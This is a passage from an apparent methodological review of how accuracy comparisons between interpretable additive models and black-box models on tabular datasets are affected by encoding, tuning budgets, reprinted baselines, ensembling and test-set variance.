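| NODE-GA2M | GA2M | Target | 92.3 |
| NODE | Black box | Target | 91.9 |
| Splines | GAM | – | 91.8 |
| NBM | GAM | Target | 91.8 |
| NAM | GAM | Target | 91.0 |

Most of the models score either about 92.7% or about 91.8%, with standard deviations mostly of 0.3 points. Several of the lower scores belong to neural models with target encoding. The encoding may be the cause, since trees can divide up categories themselves, while a neural model has to work with a single averaged number for each category.

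Comparing NODE with NODE-GAM tests this explanation directly. Chang and colleagues gave both models the same target encoding and quantile transformation, yet NODE-GAM scored 0.8 points higher. A model can reach 92.7% with target encoding, so the encoding alone cannot explain the gap.

The differences between the GAMs may be better explained by whether they can fit curves with sudden jumps. The EBM, NODE-GAM and ProtoNAM can, and all three score 92.7%. Splines, the NBM and the NAM tend to fit smoother curves, and they score between 91.0% and 91.8%. Jumps could matter for at least one feature in the Income dataset, capital gains, which is zero for most people and very large for a few. NODE remains an exception, since it can fit jumps but scores only 91.9%. Within the NODE family, the score falls from 92.7% to 92.3% to 91.9% as the model allows more interactions, which may be a sign of overfitting.

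Target encoding could still contribute to the difference between NODE and NODE-GAM, even though both models use the same encoding. A model that combines many features has more ways to exploit a code that reveals the training outcomes, so a flaw in the encoding might harm NODE more than NODE-GAM.

The ProtoNAM comparison has a similar problem. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang used target encoding for the neural baselines, which they say cannot process categories directly. They used ordinal encoding for ProtoNAM because it can divide a feature's range into pieces. The NBM and ProtoNAM therefore differ in both design and encoding, and either could explain the 0.9-point difference between them. The paper tests the parts of ProtoNAM's design separately, but only on Housing, which has no categorical features.

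Training each model with each encoding would settle the matter. Six models (XGBoost, the EBM, splines, NODE, NODE-GAM and the NBM) and three encodings (one-hot, ordinal and out-of-fold target) would need 90 training runs over the existing five folds, plus tuning for each combination. If NODE reached 92.7% with one-hot encoding, the old encoding had lowered its accuracy. If the models ranked the same under every encoding, the cause would lie in their design or tuning. Adding leave-one-out target encoding would test whether leaked outcomes affect NODE most.

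*Interpretable vs Learned Encoders* applies much the same design to about 590,000 card transactions, changing the encoder while keeping the learner, folds and procedure fixed. It covers boosted trees and deep networks, and notes that earlier studies had not varied the encoder across both.

According to Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, the MIMIC-III file that Chang and colleagues shared already has its categories in one-hot form, so anyone using it must rebuild the original columns before testing native handling of categories. Xiong and colleagues suggest that one-hot form suits ordinary neural networks and may explain why the pairwise version of ProtoNAM scored slightly below the pairwise NAM, at 0.820 against 0.825. That difference is smaller than the standard deviations, so it may be due to chance. Some of the file's 57 features are probably one-hot columns too, so it probably has fewer distinct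 variables than that number suggests.

### What experts do with the same data

Academic comparisons usually apply the same standard preprocessing to every dataset. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, measured the effect of tailoring it to each dataset. They reproduced the preprocessing of a top entry for each of ten Kaggle competition datasets. The entrants had combined categories, compared numbers with the average for their group, and dropped unhelpful columns. For two datasets, they had also counted the missing values in each row, which can capture the same kind of information as knowing which patients in MIMIC-II were not tested.

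The researchers then trained four neural or partly neural models and boosted trees from three libraries on both the standard and the expert versions, with extensive tuning. They submitted the predictions to Kaggle, which scored them against hidden outcomes, and recorded the share of competition entries that each model would have beaten.

Expert preprocessing changed the ranking of the models considerably and narrowed the gaps between them. CatBoost lost the clear lead it had held on the standard versions. Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues explain that CatBoost already performs some of the experts' steps internally, such as encoding categories by their outcomes and combining them. So when every model received the same raw table, CatBoost's data still got more preparation than its rivals' data.

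On two datasets, changing only the treatment of the categories was enough to transform the share of entries that a model would have beaten:

| Dataset | Treatment of categories | CatBoost | XGBoost | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance claims by drivers | Native | 71% | 69% | 54% |
| Insurance claims by drivers | One-hot | 97% | 99% | 94% |
| Insurance claims management | Native | 100% | 40% | 35% |
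| Insurance claims management | Target | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The two datasets needed different encodings. The largest categorical feature has 104 values in the driver dataset and 18,210 in the claims-management dataset, where one-hot encoding would add thousands of nearly empty columns. CatBoost looks far better than XGBoost on the claims-management dataset with native handling of categories, but the two perform almost equally well with target encoding.

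These figures exaggerate the differences in accuracy. When many competitors submit similar solutions, a tiny improvement can move an entry past hundreds of others. The experiments required too many resources to repeat, so the results have no error bars. Expert preprocessing did not always help. On two datasets, the best single model beat slightly fewer entries with it than without it (93.7% instead of 95.3% on one, and 87.1% instead of 89.6% on the other).

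The study did not include a GAM or a linear model, so it cannot show whether expert preprocessing narrows the gap between interpretable models and black boxes. *TabPrep* comes closer to answering this. Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues added automatically generated features to 51 datasets from TabArena, a benchmark for tabular models, and retrained a linear model, LightGBM, a neural network and a tabular foundation model. All four improved on average, and the linear model became competitive with random forests and simple neural networks that had only minimal preprocessing.

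This helps interpretable models less than it seems to, because the method can give a model up to 2,000 features, including ratios of columns and averages for random combinations of categories. A linear model with 2,000 such inputs is still a weighted sum, but nobody could usefully interpret it. Preprocessing can hide complexity in the same way as extra pair terms, so anyone comparing models should count derived features when judging how interpretable each model is.

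A few well-chosen features can make a model both more accurate and easier to interpret. *TabPrep* targets, among other patterns, numbers whose meaning depends on a category. In Adult Income, forty hours a week might be long for one occupation and short for another. A GAM with separate curves for hours and occupation cannot represent this, but it can use one added feature, the person's hours minus the average for their occupation, whose curve would be easy to explain. Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues report that none of the models they analysed learned such group-dependent shifts without an added feature, so black-box models might benefit too.

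If each model has its own preprocessing, researchers can bias the comparison by trying ten encodings for their own model and one for each baseline. A fairer procedure gives every model the same encoding and scaling options and chooses among them on the training rows, as part of the hyperparameter search. Matteucci and colleagues used a version of this, repeating the preprocessing inside each training fold. It took so much computation that they limited it to their 30 smallest datasets and left out boosted trees. The computation should be manageable for three or four datasets the size of Adult Income.

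## Choosing and tuning the baselines

On California Housing, XGBoost has an RMSE of 0.532 in the table by Agarwal and colleagues and 0.443 in the one by Radenovic and colleagues, a difference of about $9,000. An EBM with pairs scores 0.492, which falls between the two. Whether a GA2M appears more accurate than the usual black box on this dataset therefore depends on which XGBoost result is used as the baseline.

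### Two scores for the same baseline

The two groups tested four other models in common:

| Model | Agarwal and colleagues | Radenovic and colleagues | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.728 | 0.735 | +0.007 |
| NAM | 0.562 | 0.572 | +0.010 |
| EBM without pairs | 0.557 | 0.559 | +0.002 |
| Neural network | 0.492 | 0.501 | +0.009 |
| XGBoost | 0.532 | 0.443 | −0.089 |

The difference most likely arose because the second group tuned XGBoost better. The splits also differ, since the first group averaged over five folds and the second used a single split with ten seeds, but this explains little of the difference. An easier test set should have helped the other four models too, and they all scored slightly worse on the second group's split. The change for XGBoost is also more than six times the standard deviation of 0.014 that Agarwal and colleagues found across their folds.

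This reasoning is not proof. A split could in principle favour XGBoost alone, for example if more of the test areas had close neighbours in the training set, which a linear model or a GAM cannot exploit. The neural network could exploit them, and its score hardly changed, but networks are less suited than trees to dividing a map into small boxes. Different software versions might also have contributed.

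Neither paper gives enough detail to rule these possibilities out. Agarwal and colleagues' hyperparameter appendix covers every model in their table except XGBoost. Radenovic and colleagues list the ranges they searched for XGBoost but not the settings they chose. Running XGBoost with several settings on one fixed split would show whether tuning alone can lower its error from 0.53 to 0.44, and would take very little computing time on a table of this size.

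The answer matters because the accuracy lost by choosing a GAM differs so much between the two tables. The EBM without pairs has an RMSE 0.025 higher than XGBoost's in the first table and 0.116 higher in the second. In the experiments by Agarwal and colleagues, their own neural network had a clearly lower error than XGBoost on Housing, which suggests that XGBoost could probably do better, although they describe it as an upper bound on the achievable accuracy.

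### What tuning is worth

XGBoost's most important hyperparameters are the number of trees, their depth, and the learning rate, which is the fraction of each new tree's correction that the model applies. A tree of depth three tests at most three features before it makes a prediction, so a sum of such trees can't represent an interaction among four or more features, however many trees there are. A lower learning rate usually makes the model more accurate but requires more trees. With a poor combination of settings, training ends too early for the model to learn the pattern or continues until the model fits noise in the training data.

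Many researchers look for good settings by random search. They draw combinations at random, train a model with each, and keep the one with the best validation score. If 5% of the combinations are good, the chance that n draws include at least one of them is

$$1 - 0.95^n$$

In a random hyperparameter search, the chance that at least one draw lands in the best 5% of the search space is 5% for one draw, 54% for 15, 79% for 30 and 95% for 60. A model tuned with 30 draws therefore has a considerable advantage over one run with a single setting, unless that setting happens to be a good default.

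In *When Do Neural Nets Outperform Boosted Trees on Tabular Data?*, McElfresh, Khandagale and colleagues (2023) ran 19 algorithms on 176 datasets, with up to 30 hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. On a surprisingly large number of datasets, either boosted trees and neural networks performed about equally well, or light tuning of the boosted trees mattered more than the choice between the two families. The study compared two kinds of black box, but if light tuning can outweigh that choice, it can also outweigh a small gap between an EBM and XGBoost.

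Chang and colleagues measured how much tuning improves an interpretable model, the GA2M. On Year, the song dataset, its mean squared error was 80.56 with default settings and 79.57 after tuning, compared with 78.53 for XGBoost, so tuning roughly halved the gap. Across their six large datasets, they reported that the default settings gave between 0.4% and 3.7% more error than tuned settings.

Default settings can also perform badly. Nori and colleagues used them for every model when they introduced the EBM software. On a credit-card fraud detection dataset, XGBoost had an AUROC of 0.981 and LightGBM only 0.685. The two libraries build boosted trees in much the same way, so LightGBM's defaults were probably poorly suited to a dataset in which fewer than one transaction in 500 is fraudulent. If LightGBM had been the only black-box model in the comparison, the EBM, with an AUROC of 0.975, would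 have made interpretable models seem far more accurate than black-box ones.

With the same default settings, the EBM scored 0.928 on Adult Income and XGBoost scored 0.922. When Krishnamoorthy tuned both models lightly, XGBoost led slightly, with 0.929 to the EBM's 0.927. On a heart-disease dataset with 303 patients, the EBM led by 4.6 points with default settings and by 1.2 points with light tuning. The splits differed, and 303 patients are too few for a precise comparison, but both changes are in the direction expected if XGBoost's defaults were too flexible for small tables.

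### Unequal searches

Chang and colleagues searched much harder for good settings for their own models than for the black boxes. For NODE-GAM and its GA2M version, they drew random combinations of the number of layers, the number and depth of trees, several kinds of regularisation and other settings. The options they list allow more than 180,000 combinations, not counting the seed, which they also varied. Some of the settings they report as best, such as a feature-sampling rate of 0.2, are not among the listed options, so the real search was wider. They do not report how many combinations they tried.

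For XGBoost on the medium-sized datasets, they fixed the depth at 3 and the learning rate at 0.1, and chose the number of trees by early stopping, which ended training once the validation score had not improved for 50 rounds. They gave the random forest 1,000 trees and left its other settings at their defaults. They concluded that their GA2M "slightly outperforms full-complexity models", their term for black boxes.

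The GA2M beats XGBoost on six of the eight medium-sized datasets, but on four of those six the gaps are between 0.2 and 0.4 points of AUROC. A modest hyperparameter search for XGBoost might have closed them.

Two other datasets suggest that the fixed settings limited XGBoost's accuracy. On Wine, where models predict quality ratings from laboratory measurements, XGBoost's RMSE of 0.75 is the worst of all nine models, including the GAMs. The random forest and NODE score 0.61 and 0.64, so the data contain interactions that a black box can learn. On Bikeshare, XGBoost is about as accurate as the two GA2Ms, while NODE and the random forest, at 42.2, have much lower errors. At depth 3, XGBoost could combine at most three features, only one more than a GA2M. Deeper trees might have brought it closer to the other two black boxes.

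An unequal search does not always produce an unfair result. Chang and colleagues hardly tuned the EBM, because they found its performance was very stable once they had set it to average many runs. It still did about as well as NODE-GAM. NODE received the same kind of random search as their own models and often did worse than the GA2M. So a fixed setting may be adequate for one model and poor for another, and researchers can only find out which by running a search.

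Radenovic and colleagues were more even-handed. They list search ranges for every model, including up to 1,000 trees of unlimited depth for XGBoost and 1,000 to 16,000 rounds for the EBM. But they do not give the number of trials, and they publish the chosen settings only for their own models. The ranges alone do not show how good a search was. XGBoost's learning rate, for example, ranged from 0 to 1. If they drew values evenly from that range, only about one trial in ten would have had a rate below 0.1, where many good settings lie.

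### Tuning on the first fold

To save computing time, Chang and colleagues tuned their models on the first of the five folds and used the same settings for the other four. This let some information about the test rows influence the models.

Suppose researchers split a table of 10,000 rows into five folds of 2,000. In the first run, they test on fold 1, train on 6,400 of the other rows, and choose the settings that score best on the remaining 1,600. In the second run, they keep those settings and test on fold 2. But the first run already used all of fold 2's rows for training or validation, including about 400 for validation. The same is true of folds 3, 4 and 5. In four of the five runs, then, the researchers test on supposedly unseen rows that had already helped them choose the settings.

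The effect is probably small, because a handful of hyperparameters can hold very little information about individual rows. But it can only benefit models that were tuned, and those with the widest search had the most to gain. XGBoost and the random forest could not benefit, because XGBoost's depth and learning rate and the random forest's settings were fixed in advance. When leads are as small as 0.2 points, even a slight benefit could change the ranking.

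Krishnamoorthy avoided this problem with nested cross-validation. Each of five outer folds served once as the test set. Within each outer training set, Krishnamoorthy compared the settings using three inner folds, then trained a new model with the best setting on the whole outer training set. With eight XGBoost settings, this took 24 inner training runs and one final run per outer fold, or 125 runs per dataset. These runs take little compute for XGBoost on a small table but could be impractical for a large neural network.

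Scores in two of the other papers may have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues compared NAM settings on one training and validation split in each of the five folds, but they list only one chosen combination of settings per dataset. Xiong and colleagues also list one combination of NAE settings per dataset, although they tested the model on five folds for four of the six datasets.

### Grids that are too narrow

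A careful procedure cannot find a good setting that is not in the grid. The EBM's own developers provide a useful standard. Nori and colleagues explained that they had chosen the default settings of the time for speed, and recommended others for the best accuracy. These are the settings in four papers:

| Source | Boosting rounds | Learning rate | Inner and outer bags | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
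| Nori and colleagues (recommended) | 5,000 | 0.01 | 100 and 100 | – |
| Chang and colleagues | Up to 20,000 | – | 100 and 100 | 16 to 128 |
| Radenovic and colleagues | 1,000 to 16,000 | Searched | 1 to 128 each | 0 to 512 |
| Krishnamoorthy | 200 | 0.01 or 0.05 | – | 5 |

An outer bag is a complete EBM trained on its own random sample of the rows, and the software averages the results. Inner bags repeat this sampling and averaging within each boosting step.

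The 2026 grid allows 200 rounds instead of the recommended 5,000, which could matter. In a simplified calculation where each round removes 1% of the error that the model could still correct, 200 rounds would leave about 13% of that error (0.99^200), and 5,000 would leave almost none. At a learning rate of 0.05, 200 rounds would be enough, which may be why tuning on the inner folds selected the higher rate 68% of the time.

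The EBM still had the highest average AUROC in Krishnamoorthy's study despite its narrow grid, and it might have led by more with the recommended settings. But the grids for the black boxes were narrow too. XGBoost could have 100 or 200 trees, a depth of 3 or 4, and a learning rate of 0.03 or 0.1. The inner folds selected 200 trees in 68% of cases, a depth of 4 in 61%, and a learning rate of 0.1 in 68%, so even larger values might have been better. The whole XGBoost search took less than eight seconds per outer fold on average, so there was time to try many more settings.

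The comparison with LightGBM suggests how much the grid could matter. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves, whereas Krishnamoorthy allowed LightGBM up to 31. On a yes-or-no version of the wine-quality data, LightGBM had an AUROC of 0.910, XGBoost 0.885 and the EBM 0.857. The EBM therefore trails the best black box by 5.3 points, or by only 2.8 if LightGBM is left out. LightGBM and XGBoost differ by just 0.15 points on average over the 24 real datasets. Krishnamoorthy reasonably concludes from this that the choice between them makes little difference overall, though it can still make a large difference on a particular dataset.

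### Reprinted scores

The black-box scores in a new paper may be years old. In the 2026 table by Xiong and colleagues, every XGBoost score matches one from an earlier paper:

| Dataset | XGBoost score | Earlier table with the same score | XGBoost settings in that table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 0.844 | Chang and colleagues | Depth 3, learning rate 0.1 |
| MIMIC-III | 0.819 | Chang and colleagues | Depth 3, learning rate 0.1 |
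| Income | 0.928 | Chang and colleagues | Depth 3, learning rate 0.1 |
| Credit | 0.978 | Chang and colleagues | Depth 3, learning rate 0.1 |
| Year | 78.53 | Chang and colleagues | Those of an earlier paper |
| Housing | 0.443 | Radenovic and colleagues | Searched, choice not published |

The standard deviations also match, except on Housing, where the earlier table has 0.0006 and the 2026 table has 0.000. The Year score is the oldest. Chang and colleagues say they took their XGBoost results for large datasets from *Neural Oblivious Decision Ensembles*, the 2019 paper by Popov, Morozov and Babenko that introduced NODE. Xiong and colleagues name the code they used for most of the other baselines but not for XGBoost, so they could have either copied the XGBoost scores or rerun the model.

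Either way, the XGBoost row combines the tuning decisions of three different groups. The NAE beats XGBoost on three of the four datasets where the figures match the fixed settings, with AUROCs of 0.847 against 0.844 on MIMIC-II, 0.825 against 0.819 on MIMIC-III, and 0.982 against 0.978 on Credit. On Housing, where Radenovic and colleagues had searched for good settings, it narrowly loses, at 0.451 against 0.443 (lower is better). Most of these differences are within one standard deviation, but the Housing result is better evidence of whether the NAE matches a well-tuned black box than the three wins are.

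Reprinted scores can also be misleading when the new model was tested differently. On MIMIC-II, Radenovic and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.855 for the NBM and 0.832 for NODE-GAM. They reprinted the NODE-GAM score from Chang and colleagues, who had averaged it over five folds, but the NBM's score comes from a single test set of 4,902 patients, the size of one fold.

That test set was probably easier than average. Radenovic and colleagues got 0.854 when they ran the NAM on it, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had reported 0.830 over five folds. The 2026 results support this explanation. When Xiong and colleagues tested all three models on five folds, the NAM scored 0.834, the NBM 0.833 and NODE-GAM 0.832, so the NBM no longer led. Radenovic and colleagues had used the right data files and cited the source of the score, but the two scores they compared were not measured on the same test data.

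### Which black boxes to include

The choice of black box can change which type of model appears more accurate on a dataset. Radenovic and colleagues conclude that pairwise interactions are enough to match or beat black-box models on six of seven datasets, all except CoverType. This holds only against their neural network. On Housing, where lower scores are better, their own GA2M scored 0.478, compared with 0.501 for the network and 0.443 for XGBoost.

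The order of the two black boxes is reversed on CoverType, where the GA2M got 89.1% of cases right, XGBoost 88.6% and the network 96.9%. The GA2M would have appeared to lose only on Housing if XGBoost had been the only black box, and only on CoverType if the network had been.

In the table by Chang and colleagues, a random forest is the best model on MIMIC-II and Wine, and NODE is the best on MIMIC-III and Bikeshare. Their GA2M beats XGBoost on six of eight datasets but beats the best black box on only two. Taking the best of three test scores somewhat overstates the black boxes' accuracy, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance. Choosing the black box by its validation score and then reporting that model's test score is fairer.

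The 2026 table by Xiong and colleagues does not include a random forest. Its black boxes are a neural network, NODE and XGBoost, of which XGBoost does best on MIMIC-II, at 0.844. Three of the four GA2Ms and the NAE beat it, with scores between 0.846 and 0.848. The random forest's score of 0.854 on MIMIC-II would put it ahead of every interpretable model in the table.

At near-default settings, the random forest had the lowest score of any model on MIMIC-III, Income and Credit, and its lead on MIMIC-II was smaller than the standard deviation. These are good reasons to leave it out, but tuning could have improved its results on MIMIC-III, Income and Credit. For example, requiring more rows in each leaf can stop a forest from fitting noise.

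A black box can also perform poorly because it was poorly tuned. In the 2026 table, NODE has an RMSE of 0.523 on Housing, while its GA2M version has 0.476. The GA2M is a more restricted form of the same network, so it should not have a large advantage unless NODE overfits or has unsuitable settings. Xiong and colleagues publish search ranges only for the NAE, so it is hard to tell which happened.

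Tabular foundation models are now the most important missing baseline. These networks, usually pretrained on artificial tables, take the whole training set as input along with the new rows and predict those rows directly, so they need little or no tuning. McElfresh and colleagues found that an early one, TabPFN, had the best average performance of their 19 algorithms, even though they had to limit it to 3,000 training rows.

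That limit has since risen. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) presented a version for tables with up to 10,000 rows. On classification tasks, it took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest baselines tuned for four hours. Later in 2025, Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues raised the limit to 50,000 rows in *TabPFN-2.5*, which is enough for Housing, both MIMIC tables and Income. They report that the model beat XGBoost on every classification dataset of up to 10,000 rows in their benchmark when both used default settings. Comparing defaults favours a model that needs no tuning, but they also report a substantial lead over tuned tree-based models.

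The developers of the foundation models ran both 2025 comparisons, and neither shows how well the models would do on the tables in the GAM papers. But the results make it unsafe to assume that XGBoost is the best a black box can do on a small table. If a foundation model scored well below 0.443 on Housing, the NAE and the GA2Ms would no longer look so close to the best black box.

Foundation models also create a new risk of leakage. If a network was pretrained on real public tables, those tables may have included Housing or Income, along with the test rows. Pretraining only on artificial tables avoids this, so a paper that uses a foundation model as a baseline should state what data the model was pretrained on.

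### One model against a hundred

Researchers often train the same model several times and average the predictions, which is called ensembling. It improves accuracy because the random errors of the individual models partly cancel out. If each model's predictions have a variance of σ² between runs, and any two runs have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of M runs is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

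With a correlation of 0.8 between runs, averaging 20 runs removes 19% of the variance, and averaging 100 removes 19.8%. Going from one run to 20 therefore reduces the variance far more than going from 20 to 100.

The papers make both kinds of comparison. Agarwal and colleagues averaged 20 NAMs, 20 neural networks and 100 EBMs in each fold, which is close to fair by this formula. They do not mention averaging for XGBoost. Chang and colleagues compared a single NODE-GAM with an EBM that used 100 inner and 100 outer bags. They averaged the NODE-GAM's five most recent saved versions from the same training run, but these are usually much more alike than models trained separately.

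Chang and colleagues also tested how much averaging helps the NAM. These are their AUROCs, in per cent:

| Dataset | NODE-GAM | Single NAM | Averaged NAMs | EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-II | 83.2 | 82.4 | 83.0 | 83.5 |
| Credit | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.4 |
| COMPAS | 74.2 | 73.8 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

The NODE-GAM paper emphasises that NODE-GAM beats a single NAM on all three datasets. Comparing one network with another is reasonable, and one network takes less compute to train than many. But averaging several NAMs shrinks NODE-GAM's lead from 0.8 points to 0.2 on MIMIC-II and from 0.6 to 0.1 on Credit. Averaging 20 copies of NODE-GAM might likewise let it overtake the EBM on MIMIC-II. On COMPAS, averaging made no real difference to the NAM, so the benefit has to be measured each time.

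Averaging models may also explain part of the Housing table at the start of this section. The NAM and the neural network both scored about 0.01 better for Agarwal and colleagues, who averaged 20 models, than for Radenovic and colleagues, who reported the mean score of ten separate runs. If averaging explains some of that gap, the difference between the two splits had even less effect than the table suggests.

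GAMs remain just as interpretable when they are ensembled. The average of 100 curves for age is still one curve for age, provided that the software averages the contributions before it converts their sum into a probability. Averaging 100 different decision trees, however, produces a forest that nobody can read. Comparing averaged EBMs with a single decision tree is therefore fair to both as interpretable models. Comparing them with a single XGBoost model or neural network is harder to justify, because ensembling would not make a black box any less interpretable.

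### Equal budgets

These examples suggest some rules for anyone who builds such a table:

- Rerun every baseline on the same splits. If that is impossible, mark each copied score with its source, its settings and the test rows it comes from.
- Give every model the same number of trials or the same computing time, and publish both figures along with the chosen settings.
- Include the settings that a model's own developers recommend among its trials, and widen a range whenever the best value lies at its edge.
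- Choose the settings separately within each fold.
- Average the same number of runs for every model that can benefit without becoming unreadable, or report the scores both with and without averaging.
- Include black boxes of several kinds, such as boosted trees, a random forest, a neural network and, on small tables, a foundation model.

The main objection to these rules is that an equal number of trials does not mean equal tuning effort. Thirty trials thoroughly cover a linear model with one important hyperparameter but barely sample the options for NODE-GAM. A model with good defaults may need no search, partly because its developers have already spent years tuning those defaults on other datasets.

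Giving each model the same computing time favors fast software. In Krishnamoorthy's study, comparing four settings of RuleFit took 126 seconds per outer fold, while comparing eight settings of XGBoost took about eight seconds. In the time RuleFit needed for four settings, XGBoost could have tried about 130 and the EBM about 24. Speed may matter to a hospital with one computer, but it has little to do with which model is most accurate in the end. Equal time is also harder to interpret when models run on different hardware. Chang and colleagues trained their networks on a graphics processor for up to 20 hours each, and ran the EBM on a machine with 32 ordinary processors.

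Plotting each model's test score against the size of its search would show these differences. For each budget of, say, 1, 5, 20 and 60 trials, researchers would pick the setting with the best validation score and report its test score. If XGBoost's curve is still improving at 60 trials, its final score understates what it can do. An EBM curve that is flat from the first trial would show that the model needs no tuning, which is an advantage. Most of the extra computation goes into the 60 trials, because the smaller budgets can reuse them.

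A tuning budget cannot account for the work that went into designing the new model. Its designers may have spent months changing the architecture until it did well on MIMIC-II and Housing, and none of those attempts count as trials in the final search. Comparisons run by people who designed none of the models avoid most of this imbalance, although those people will still know some libraries better than others.

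## Repeating runs and judging whether a difference is real

A model's score changes when researchers retrain it with a new seed or test it on different rows, so chance contributes to every gap between two models. Many of the AUROC gaps in the GAM papers are between 0.001 and 0.01. To judge whether a gap that small reflects a real difference, a reader needs to know how much the scores would vary if someone repeated the whole experiment. The plus-or-minus figures beside the scores often cover only a small part of that variation.

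### What a plus-or-minus figure measures

A repeated experiment can differ from the original in its seed, training rows, test rows and, if tuning is rerun, its hyperparameters.

In the GAM papers, the plus-or-minus figure is a standard deviation, which measures how far single runs typically fall from their average. It reflects only what the researchers changed between runs:

| Design | Used by | What changes between runs |
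|---|---|---|
| Ten seeds on one split | Radenovic and colleagues; Xiong and colleagues for Housing and Year | Seed |
| Five folds with fixed hyperparameters | Chang and colleagues for their medium-sized datasets; Xiong and colleagues for MIMIC, Income and Credit | Test rows and training rows, along with some randomness in training |
| Nested cross-validation | Krishnamoorthy | Test rows, training rows and tuning |

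A single table can mix two of these designs. Xiong and colleagues report 0.847 ± 0.014 for the NAE on MIMIC-II and 0.451 ± 0.002 on Housing. The ± value measures variation across folds for MIMIC-II but across seeds for Housing, so the smaller value doesn't show that the Housing result is more certain. On Housing, the NAE trails XGBoost by 0.008, four times the NAE's standard deviation over seeds. But Agarwal and colleagues found that XGBoost's score on Housing had a standard deviation of 0.014 across folds, so a new test set could move either score by more than the gap.

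Two papers happen to have tested the same four models in both ways. The standard deviations over ten seeds come from Radenovic and colleagues, and those over five folds from Xiong and colleagues:

| Model | MIMIC-II, seeds | MIMIC-II, folds | Credit, seeds | Credit, folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAM | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.0027 | 0.015 |
| NBM | 0.0004 | 0.013 | 0.0014 | 0.007 |
| NAM with pairs | 0.0011 | 0.012 | 0.0032 | 0.007 |
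| NBM with pairs | 0.0010 | 0.012 | 0.0017 | 0.007 |

On MIMIC-II, the standard deviation of the two plain GAMs' scores is about 30 times as large across five folds as across ten seeds, so the variance across seeds is roughly a thousandth of the variance across folds. On Credit, the standard deviation across folds is only two to six times as large as across seeds, so a single training run is a less reliable guide there.

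The general pattern matches the findings of *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), a study of deep learning. It found that most evaluations focus on random starting weights, which contribute only a small part of the variance. They contributed about as much as the hyperparameter differences that remain after tuning, and much less than how the data was split into training and test sets. The study recommends varying as many sources of variance as possible, using several random splits instead of one fixed test set, and accounting for the resulting variance before declaring one algorithm better.

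When the intended use calls for a spatial or time-based split, researchers can vary the regions or the cut-off date instead of splitting at random.

### An easy test set

Radenovic and colleagues count the NBM's win over NODE-GAM on MIMIC-II among seven wins on eight datasets, but the NBM was scored on a single test set of 4,902 patients and NODE-GAM on five folds. The plus-or-minus figures therefore measure different kinds of variation. The NBM's figure of 0.0004 is over ten seeds, while NODE-GAM's figure of 0.0110 is over the folds. The gap of 0.023 between the two models' scores is more than 50 times the first figure but only about twice the second.

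Over five folds the lead almost disappeared, and the NAM's score fell too, so the single test set was probably an easy one. *Gaussian Process Neural Additive Models* (Zhang, Barr and Paisley, 2024) provides more evidence for this, with results for further models on a MIMIC-II split that has the same numbers of training, validation and test rows as the one in the NBM paper. In the first column of the table below, the linear and EBM scores come from Zhang and colleagues, and the others come from Radenovic and colleagues. The five-fold scores come from the table by Xiong and colleagues.

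| Model | One test set | Five folds | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.019 |
| EBM | 0.851 | 0.835 | 0.016 |
| NAM | 0.854 | 0.834 | 0.020 |
| NBM | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.022 |
| NAM with pairs | 0.864 | 0.843 | 0.021 |
| NBM with pairs | 0.869 | 0.848 | 0.021 |

All six models scored about 0.02 higher on the single test set. They include models as different as a linear model and a neural GA2M, so the most likely explanation is that this test set contained patients whose outcomes were easier to predict.

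That explanation assumes that nothing else raised all the scores. The NBM paper's larger training set could have, but 9% more rows should barely help a linear model with 17 features, and that model's score rose by 0.019. The paper's split has 17,155 training rows, or 70% of the table, whereas the procedure that Chang and colleagues describe leaves 64%, or about 15,700. The two splits therefore can't be identical, although Radenovic and colleagues say they used NODE-GAM's splits.

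Tuning is another possible explanation, since Xiong and colleagues may have found worse settings for the NAM and the NBM. It would not explain the EBM's scores, because Zhang and colleagues ran the EBM with default settings and it still scored higher on the single test set than in the five-fold results. Xiong and colleagues marked the five-fold score in the ProtoNAM paper as reprinted from Chang and colleagues, who had averaged many runs.

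The last assumption is that NODE-GAM would have benefited as much as the other models. If it had gained 0.016 to 0.022, it would have scored 0.848 to 0.854, and the NBM's lead would have been 0.001 to 0.007. Running NODE-GAM on those 4,902 patients would test this assumption.

The 2024 paper probably has the same mismatch. Zhang and colleagues say they used the same split for every algorithm, but their NODE-GAM scores on MIMIC-II, MIMIC-III and Credit all equal the published five-fold averages. As a result, NODE-GAM appears to trail every other GAM in their MIMIC-II column by about 0.02, roughly the advantage the easy test set gave the others.

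### How much luck to expect

Readers can estimate the effect of the test rows without running anything. In 1982, James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, meaning its typical distance from the value that an unlimited supply of similar test cases would give:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}}$$

Here A is the AUROC, n₁ is the number of positive cases, and n₀ is the number of negative cases. Q₁ = A/(2 − A) approximates the chance that two random positive cases both score above one random negative case. Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) approximates the chance that one random positive case scores above two random negative cases.

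A MIMIC-II fold has about 600 deaths and 4,300 survivors. With an AUROC of 0.84, A² is 0.7056, Q₁ is 0.7241 and Q₂ is 0.7670. The three terms in the numerator are about 0.1, 11.1 and 263.8, and they sum to 275. Dividing by 600 × 4,300 gives 0.000107, and the square root of that, 0.0103, is the standard error of the AUROC.

The easy test set was about two standard errors above average. Chance alone would produce a deviation at least that large, in either direction, in about one test set in 20. Chance could therefore explain the result, but other explanations remain possible.

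Almost all of the total comes from the third term, and dividing that term by n₁n₀ nearly cancels the number of survivors, so the standard error depends mainly on the number of deaths. This matters most for Credit, which has 284,807 transactions but only 492 frauds. Each test fold contains about 57,000 transactions, including about 98 frauds. At an AUROC of 0.98, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0100, almost the same as for MIMIC-II, even though the fold has more than eleven times as many rows.

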